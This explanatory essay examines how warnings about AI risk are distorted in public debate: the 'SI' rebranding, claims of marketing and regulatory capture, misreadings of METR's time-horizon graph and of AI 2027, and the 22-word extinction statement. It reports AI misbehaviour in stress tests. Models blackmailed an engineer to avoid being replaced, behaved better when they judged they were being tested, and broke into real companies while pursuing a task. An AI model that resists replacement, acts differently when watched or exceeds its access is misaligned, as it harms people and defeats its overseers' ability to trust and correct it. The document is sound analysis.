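An exchange that Hendrix reports shows how easily the public and specialist meanings of "superintelligence" can be confused. On 13 November, with flights grounded across the United States, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether the cause might be "an AI related error". Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here", and added that nobody could rule anything out yet. Anyone who knew only the specialist meaning would have thought he was declining to rule out that a superintelligence had stopped the planes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence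 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, mentions a White House competition for children to explore "super intelligence", and also reports Sanders's call for a ban. A parent who thought the term meant the same thing in both cases might think that the senator wanted to ban what the children were exploring.

The new name may not catch on. Giella found that a State Department page opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their descriptions. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence", which would restore something like the specialist meaning. But not all companies are resisting.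 Hendrix notes that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI, and that Mark Zuckerberg used the president's term on a call with investors. Insiders who want to warn about superintelligence now have to say which kind they mean, which few did before September.

### Robots from the cinema

Many people without a specialist's background picture dangerous AI as a film robot that resents its makers and rebels. Bostrom warned in 2003 that treating superintelligence as if it were human was "a most fecund source of misconceptions". He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that served people with no desire to revolt, and his paperclip machine could be lethal without resenting anyone. The article on the Cambridge centre's website also says that the danger need not come from evil motives. Yet the NZ Herald lists "potentially malevolent computers" among Bostrom's concerns. Someone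 who expects malice may find a polite chatbot reassuring, although its politeness is no evidence about the risk Bostrom described.

Some evidence supports the idea that people already associate AI with robots. In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported on a nationally representative UK survey that asked people what AI was. They judged 42% of the answers plausible, while 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots. This association may not come from films, since people also see robots in factories and advertisements. A 2018 study by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already worry about such weapons may interpret the films differently or remember them better, so causation could run in either direction. Neither study tested whether films change how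 someone reads a warning like Hubinger's.

Older stories may have influenced the paperclip maximiser. King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Both get exactly what they asked for. The factory version, in which a machine follows a foolish order too well, may have spread so easily partly because it resembles stories readers grew up with. Few familiar tales are about a servant who was trained to want one thing and secretly came to want another.

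Fiction can also shorten the inferential distance. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the astronauts after it learns that they plan to disconnect it. HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. A viewer who remembers that scene already has a rough idea of why a machine that hates no one might resist being switched off.

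## Why do many listeners hear a warning as marketing or as a threat?

Someone who understands a warning still has to decide why the speaker is giving it. Insiders know that people worried about superintelligence before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Many others first heard the worry in September 2026 from companies preparing to sell shares to the public, and they reasonably asked what those companies stood to gain.

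The more likely a company is to issue a warning when the danger isn't real, the less that warning should change a listener's mind. For example, a listener might think there is a 1% chance that AI is as dangerous as a company says. If the company would issue the warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, Bayes' rule raises the listener's estimate to about 8%. If the listener thinks the company would issue it 90% of the time either way, the estimate stays at 1%. A warning is harder to dismiss like this when the speaker has to give something up to make it. Coxon made that point to Axios, saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

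### Advertising, or changing the subject

People who hear the warnings as advertising reason that a machine capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives a milder version of this view. It reports that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital, though it doesn't treat the post itself as a stunt.

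Staff have found it hard to answer the suspicion that their warnings are marketing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, and that he and his colleagues were scared, not marketing. Zeteo reproduced the post and asked whether they would really give up their equity once Anthropic's planned share listing brought in billions. A promise can't prove that an employee is sincere. Quitting can, as it did for Coxon, but it invites the complaint that the employee wasn't there long enough to know.

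Other critics think that talk of extinction diverts attention from existing harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate had once again pushed aside present dangers, such as military AI systems that people already use to kill. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) argue more mildly that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight and not panic.

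This complaint can be valid even if nobody is lying, since a true warning can also crowd out other news. But it fits the summer's hacking incidents less well than it fits some other harms. The Associated Press includes them among the neglected topics, although Coxon and Marks cited them as evidence and probably brought them more attention. The public wasn't completely distracted either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after Coxon's thread, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

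### Rules that suit the largest companies

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to restrain it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of U.S. airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years.

Rules can also protect large companies even when no officials are corrupt. Suppose a law requires testing and legal work that costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. In the comments on the essay by Newport, the computer scientist who quoted Hubinger's reply, one reader thought that building AI already takes so much capital that regulation would add little to the barrier to entry. Another replied that any company with enough money can buy computing power, but satisfying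 a regulator takes specialised staff.

People across American politics share this suspicion. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in the conservative Patriot Post, tells AI companies to stop pretending that they need a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent. On the left, Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting the people building AI decide how to govern it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

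These critics make two different claims. The first is that companies exaggerate or invent the danger to get favourable rules. The second is that companies shouldn't write the rules even if the danger is real. Noah can hold the second view and still take the warnings seriously.

The word "coordination" makes the suspicion worse. Insiders use it to mean a way out of a race in which no company dares to slow down alone. But an agreement among rivals to slow down together can also restrict what they produce, as cartels do, and that is what someone who thinks about competition law hears.

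### Newport's threat

Newport published his essay the day after Coxon resigned, under the title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay.* Unlike critics who suspect the warnings are advertising, he thinks the Anthropic researchers are sincere. He doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he is appalled that people who think a catastrophe is possible keep working towards it.

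Most of Newport's essay is about what he thinks Hubinger meant. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Most agents help programmers and cause no concern. Newport thinks Hubinger was probably referring to the kind involved in the summer's hacking. Those agents had hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days without supervision. He wants development of that kind to stop. He says this would have almost no effect on the companies' projected revenue, but gives no figures.

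| Newport's inference | What the Anthropic replies contain | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers believe AI could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks both write this | Yes |
| They are building a weapon, and "explicitly describe" it as one | Neither calls AI a weapon | No |
| They "likely can't prevent" the disaster | Hubinger gives a risk above 10% and says there is no plan yet | Partly, since 10% is well short of "likely" |
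| They declared "no interest in stopping" | Marks writes that many staff want to slow down | No |
| The danger comes from today's unsupervised agents | Hubinger refers to superintelligence | No |
| A "salvation ideology" drives them | Marks cites commercial incentives and fear of rivals | No, and Newport calls this a guess |
| They are "bragging" | Hubinger admits that Anthropic isn't clearly on track | Hardly, despite his cheerful tone |

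Newport would have been more accurate if he had written that Anthropic *wasn't* stopping. Neither researcher announced a halt, and when Amodei called for a slower pace a few days later, he ruled out halting training. But continuing to work while wanting everyone to slow down is different from having no interest in stopping. It may be inconsistent, or even cowardly, but it calls for a different response, because people who would welcome a collective slowdown are potential allies of anyone trying to arrange one.

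The passage about agents changes what Hubinger claimed. Newport attributes to Hubinger a claim about existing software, then offers a solution to that smaller problem. If Newport thinks superintelligence is out of reach, he could say instead that Hubinger is wrong. The two subjects overlap. Newport mentions reports of agents that can update parts of their own code, and Hubinger worries about AI that improves itself. Still, a reader who knew only the essay would think Hubinger had put the risk from a badly supervised hacking program at more than 10%.

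Newport's guess about ideology has some support outside the posts. In Interconnects, Lambert calls Coxon genuine and well-intentioned, but writes that people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, "operate with a religious energy". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Neither remark is evidence about Hubinger or Marks in particular.

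To threaten people is to announce a harm you intend to cause them, usually unless you get something you want. Hubinger and Marks announced no such intention and made no demands, so "threatened" is the wrong word for what they wrote. Their replies are closer to a confession. If a bus driver tells the passengers that the brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing and then sets off, the driver hasn't threatened anyone, but the passengers have every reason to be furious. In criminal law, knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives is recklessness. Butterick (2026) recalls in *Big AI to humanity* that within days some journalists were asking whether AI companies had committed "crimes against humanity". Butterick, a lawyer with several lawsuits against such companies, declined to comment.

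So Newport's main accusation holds even without the threat or the weapon. Researchers at a company said in public that its work might kill everyone and that it had no adequate plan, and the company carried on. Marks had argued in its defence that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Newport quotes Marks but leaves this out. The defence may well be bad, since every company in a race can use it, but readers needed to see it before deciding that only a religion could explain the company's behaviour.

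### Testing Alexander's reply

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who see the warnings as hype, distraction or a bid for favourable regulation. He calls all of these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, he cites Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Bengio turned to activism in 2023 and wasn't affiliated with a major AI company. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the warnings were advertising.

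This shows that many people worry about AI without being paid to, but not that they worry "just as" much, because Alexander doesn't compare the academics' answers with those of company staff. He also lists Paul Christiano among people who left the industry, although Christiano had joined OpenAI's board the month before. Lambert, who works outside the leading labs, takes AI-caused disasters seriously but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

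In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the researchers mean what they say and that "this isn't just marketing hype". But he thinks almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community, the circle around sites such as LessWrong. People who are financially independent of AI companies can still have picked up the same idea from the same friends. The survey partly addresses this problem because it recruited people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, whether or not they had any connection to that community.

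Alexander's better argument is that the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped that they could cooperate. Krueger, who had also been in the field for years, told the Canadian committee that the idea that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, but even he concedes that such warnings are nothing new.

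Amodei's 2017 remarks make it very hard to maintain that he invented the danger to sell shares. They also count against the idea that he thought of coordination as a way to protect Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. But they don't explain why the companies became so much louder in September 2026. The hacking incidents are one explanation and the approaching share sales are another, and the two came close together.

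Even an early warning about AI can also promote it as a business. *On AI Doom* reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". The remark sounds like a joke, but it presented AI as both a danger and a business opportunity.

Alexander's last reason is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". The public's reaction gives this some support, because it suggests that the warnings worked badly as advertising. Newport endorsed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

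But companies do run bad campaigns, so the fact that a plan is foolish is weak evidence that nobody tried it. The same warning might also impress investors, who hear that the product is powerful, and frighten parents, who hear that it is dangerous. A company used to talking to investors and engineers might not have foreseen that parents would react this way. The argument also does little to rebut the story about regulation, since independent safety standards are the sort of rule that a large company can afford to meet and a small one may not.

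### Sincere and self-interested

Alexander's evidence mostly concerns whether the speakers believe what they say, but people can believe a warning and also profit from it. A manufacturer of fire doors can be terrified of fires and still lobby for a law that requires the kind of door it makes. The law may be a good one, but the manufacturer shouldn't write it alone.

Several people who accept that the warnings are sincere make this point about AI. Ball thinks the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes the myth. Krueger rejected the publicity-stunt theory but allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and said that the desire to make "tons of money" was one reason they carried on. The blogger paddo thinks Coxon and Amodei disagreed about who should be in control, and that Amodei's public agreement with Coxon helped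 him keep control.

Examining what a company proposes is more useful than guessing whether its chief executive is frightened or trying to attract investors, because motives don't change how well a proposal would work. OpenAI, for example, told reporters that if the government won't regulate AI, independent auditors should check the labs' progress. How much protection that offers depends on who picks and pays the auditors, what they can see and whether they can stop anything.

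### Who spread the suspicion?

Some of the people accusing AI companies of self-interest also had a stake in the debate. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a study in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) examined criticism of AI safety advocates on X after Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine existed before September and spiked after Coxon's thread.

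Johnston concludes that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House produced or boosted much of this material. The group includes the industry-linked political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political advocacy. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. ABC News reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

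Johnston's method can show that these accounts were busy, but not how much of the suspicion they caused. He looked for accounts that were pushing the criticism, so his collection can't show what share of all sceptics had industry ties. People simply reacting to a huge news story would also produce a spike. To show coordination, he would need further evidence, such as shared instructions or payments, or a comparison with how accounts on the other side behaved in the same weeks. He describes some commentators' industry links as uncertain and lists others with no known ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

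Johnston also acknowledges that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to publicise AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism too. He complains that the critics accuse safety groups of running a paid influence campaign while taking part in something very similar. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't make the critics wrong. Newport and Karpf published their objections within two days of Coxon's thread, and Newport says he has no formal connection to Silicon Valley.

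Suspicion of the companies was widespread by the end of the month, but it hadn't made most people dismiss the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans held both views.

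## What is lost when a study or forecast becomes a graph, a date or a headline?

Many of the qualifications in studies and forecasts appear in error bars, methods sections and footnotes, but most people see only a graph, a date or a headline. Because the full version is public, it's often possible to find the step at which a qualification was dropped.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time-horizon graph shows AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. The New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the graph helped prompt calls for a slowdown from people such as Yoshua Bengio and Bernie Sanders.

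*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the times for the remaining tasks. Each AI system then tried every task about eight times.

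AI systems tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The team fitted a curve to each system's results to describe this decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The table shows the curve for an invented system with h = 4 hours and β = 1.

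| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This system's horizon is four hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. For the real systems in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and the model may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

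### Whose five hours?

In January 2026, METR's estimate of the "time horizon" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The hours refer to how long tasks take a person. The figure is commonly misread to mean that Claude could work alone for nearly five hours, an interpretation METR rejects on its results page. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and running for days without finishing anything wouldn't lengthen an agent's time horizon.

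Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model runs for 12 hours, but someone who sees only the title will probably think it does.

Other readers leave out what kind of task the graph covers. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, saw people on Twitter interpret the graph as showing that AI could do most tasks that take humans an hour. Ho asks why, if that were true, people still write their own emails, and answers that it is partly because an email often depends on earlier conversations and personal preferences that the AI doesn't know. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, points out that the claim about tasks in general came from the social media posts, not the paper.

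The choice of task can greatly change the result. Ho cites a calculation that would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

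In the same note, the author complains that people overstate the precision of the figures, and has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Companies also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon to a model, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, far more than METR had. The author still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months.

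The individual figures became less precise as models improved. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 20%. Leaving out tasks that anyone could look up would have reduced Opus 4.6's figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Even crediting the model with passing every task under 15 minutes would have reduced the figure, to nine hours, because the fitted curve would then have fallen more steeply.

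### Is the measure itself sound?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that people can learn almost nothing from the graph even when they read it correctly. METR measured how long the tasks take humans by timing people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that there were about three successful attempts per task. These people were also unfamiliar with the projects they were working on. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems in its code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If a contractor needs five hours for something that a company's engineer does in one, calling it a "five-hour task" exaggerates how much of the engineer's work the AI can replace.

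Witkin also objects that the contractors were paid by the hour, so slow work could earn them more. METR offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the main one. Ho thinks the payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, so their overall effect isn't obvious. Witkin's point about realism is stronger, because no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks, the half most like real work.

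Kwa and colleagues replied to complaints about the timing that if every human time is too long by the same factor, correcting the times would shrink all the horizons by that factor and leave the doubling rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors needn't be uniform. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, and correcting for that would make progress look slower.

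A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), varied the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, the opposite of what Witkin's criticism would suggest. METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. Still, errors in the human times probably didn't create the exponential trend, even if they make any single horizon figure doubtful.

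Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the trend either, but they question what equal steps on the graph mean. By their estimates, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

### The graph in November 2026

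By May 2026, models had become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

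*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates. In the update, METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design AI evaluations for its own researchers, and staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use.

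Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate, though it does say that AI "still fails the judgment test". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also includes the weakness on judgement in its headline. Both articles say that the original graph showed horizons doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave about seven months for the period since 2019.

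*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's graph with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon at 80% success on this real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates from the graph were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam had to infer those estimates from other benchmark scores, so the ratios are rough. They are good evidence against using the graph to predict how much office work AI can do, which METR had also warned against. They don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, although the word "wrong" in the title might suggest that it did.

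### The year in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published the scenario *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

Alexander explained the date on his blog when the scenario came out. When the project began, Kokotajlo's *median* was 2027, meaning he thought there was an even chance that the takeoff would happen by then, but his median had since moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his *mode*, the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been a nuisance. The other authors, including Alexander, had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80%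 of the possibilities.

The mode and the median can easily differ, because an event that might happen soon might also take decades. These numbers are invented:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 18% | 53% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% |
| Later or never | 27% | |

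"They predict it for 2027" is a poor summary of this forecast. Although 2027 is the most likely single year, the median is 2028, and the forecast gives a 65% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027.

The year in AI 2027's title encouraged this summary. In November 2025 its authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. That month, Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In December the team released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding some years later than the previous model had.

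The Guardian reported the change in January 2026 under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved about two years, from 2028 to around 2030, but a reader who thought the original was 2027 would think it had moved by three. The headline also presented the change as a delay to humanity's possible destruction, although the Guardian explained in the article that the new forecast gave no date for that. The authors replied that coverage of this kind contained substantial errors and that they had never been able to name a year with confidence.

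They had good reason to say so. According to METR's January note, one uncertain setting in their model, which controls how quickly each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier, could put the arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A forecaster who changes a median by two years amid that much uncertainty isn't admitting that the forecast failed. But the title had given the public a year to hold the authors to, and a range from 2028 to 2050 would have attracted far less attention.

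Ten months later, two commentators using different measures disagreed about whether the *AI 2027* scenario had been too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that events were running several months ahead of it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He was responding to a METR study that found AI progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before. Less than two weeks later, Naam wrote that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, since AI can speed up research a great deal without completing long, messy projects by itself. Headline writers who call *AI 2027* "on track" or "wrong" need to specify which of its predictions they mean.

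### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a document about its safety tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company, and emails showed that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. In June, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In its main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each made such threats in 96% of runs.

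The researchers had written a motive, a secret and a deadline into the scenario, and had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. When they removed both the threat of replacement and a conflict over the company's goals, the blackmail almost disappeared. Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. In its announcement on X, it called the experiments stress tests and described the person being blackmailed as "fictional".

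The 96% therefore applies only to these circumstances, much as a crash test shows only what happens to a car that hits a wall. If one real deployment in a million put a model in this position, and the model behaved as it did in the test, the overall rate of blackmail would be just under one in a million. Nobody knows how often such situations occur, so the experiment doesn't show how often users should expect blackmail.

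TechCrunch's headline in May was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", which sounds like a report of something that happened at Anthropic. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", includes the threat of removal but not the test or the model's lack of alternatives. The model did do this, so neither headline is false, but adding "in a test" would have prevented most of the confusion.

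Dismissing the result as "only a test" can also mislead, because a test, like a car's crash test, can show what might happen in real use. In one version of the study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested, so its behaviour in an obvious test might make it look safer than it is.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet by mistake. The models were recklessly pursuing an assigned task and weren't trying to save themselves, so these incidents don't confirm the blackmail result, but they do show that a test can harm people outside it.

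### Who dropped the qualification?

In all three cases the qualification was in print from the start, but it disappeared at different steps.

| Case | What disappeared | Where readers could find it | Who left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's graph | The 50% success rate | The paper's abstract | METR, in a summary on its website; later, headline writers |
| METR's graph | The limit to mostly software tasks | The paper's abstract | People sharing the graph |
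| *AI 2027* | The authors' later medians | Alexander's blog post | The authors, in the title; later, reporters |
| Blackmail test | The invented company and the limited options | Anthropic's report | Headline writers |

People who shared the simpler version were sometimes repeating METR's own words. Witkin quotes the summary on METR's website, where METR proposes measuring AI "in terms of the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without mentioning the 50%. METR's staff have since worked hard to correct misreadings. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that one of them, Sydney Von Arx, said there were "a bunch of ways" in which people read too much into the graph. But people prefer to share striking versions, so a qualification that its author leaves out of the summary is unlikely to come back later.

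Three hand-picked cases can't show how often each group is responsible. The best measurements come from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article did.

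| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, as the last column shows, but much more of it was already in the universities' press releases. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who oversells a result to the press office may do the same in an interview, and some findings may tempt everyone to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their standard, so they couldn't detect exaggeration in the article itself.

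METR's summary and the title of *AI 2027* fit this pattern because the people who did the work began the simplification. The blackmail headlines don't fit it, because Anthropic's announcement had kept the word "fictional". AI organisations usually publish their own announcements, so they have more control over the first short version than a scientist who works through a university press office. Keeping the qualifications might not reduce their publicity much, since Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more news coverage than accurate ones.

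## What have communicators done to reduce distortion, and does it work?

People who publicise AI risk may want listeners to worry more (*concern*), to be more willing to sign a petition or change their vote (*willingness to act*), or to be able to restate the claim with its conditions (*accurate understanding*). Distortion is a failure of understanding, but most tests measure concern or willingness to act.

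Even those two can come apart. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from the early summer. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About 2% did both. (The title is a loose retelling of its own poll, since people who rank two other issues higher may still care.)

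### Twenty-two words

Long statements can lose their qualifications when they are shortened, so one remedy is to write a statement too short to cut. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

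The sentence was designed to reach many people. It was short enough for any retelling to include whole, and several outlets printed it in full. In a brief preamble, the Center said people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create *common knowledge*, so that each worried expert would know how many others shared the concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

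The five-part test mostly checks for those specifics. The sentence has content and speakers but no probability, date or conditions. It has no qualifications to drop, but people could easily add things to it.

The Center for AI Safety itself changed the statement's meaning on the day it was published. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the sizes of two risks, whereas the signatories had compared priorities. Someone could think nuclear war ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe and still sign, perhaps because extinction would be worse, or because treaties on nuclear weapons already exist. Gendron's Business Insider article, *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (2023), made the same change in its headline and attributed the comparison to three chief executives.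 As in the study of health news, the exaggeration was already in the press release.

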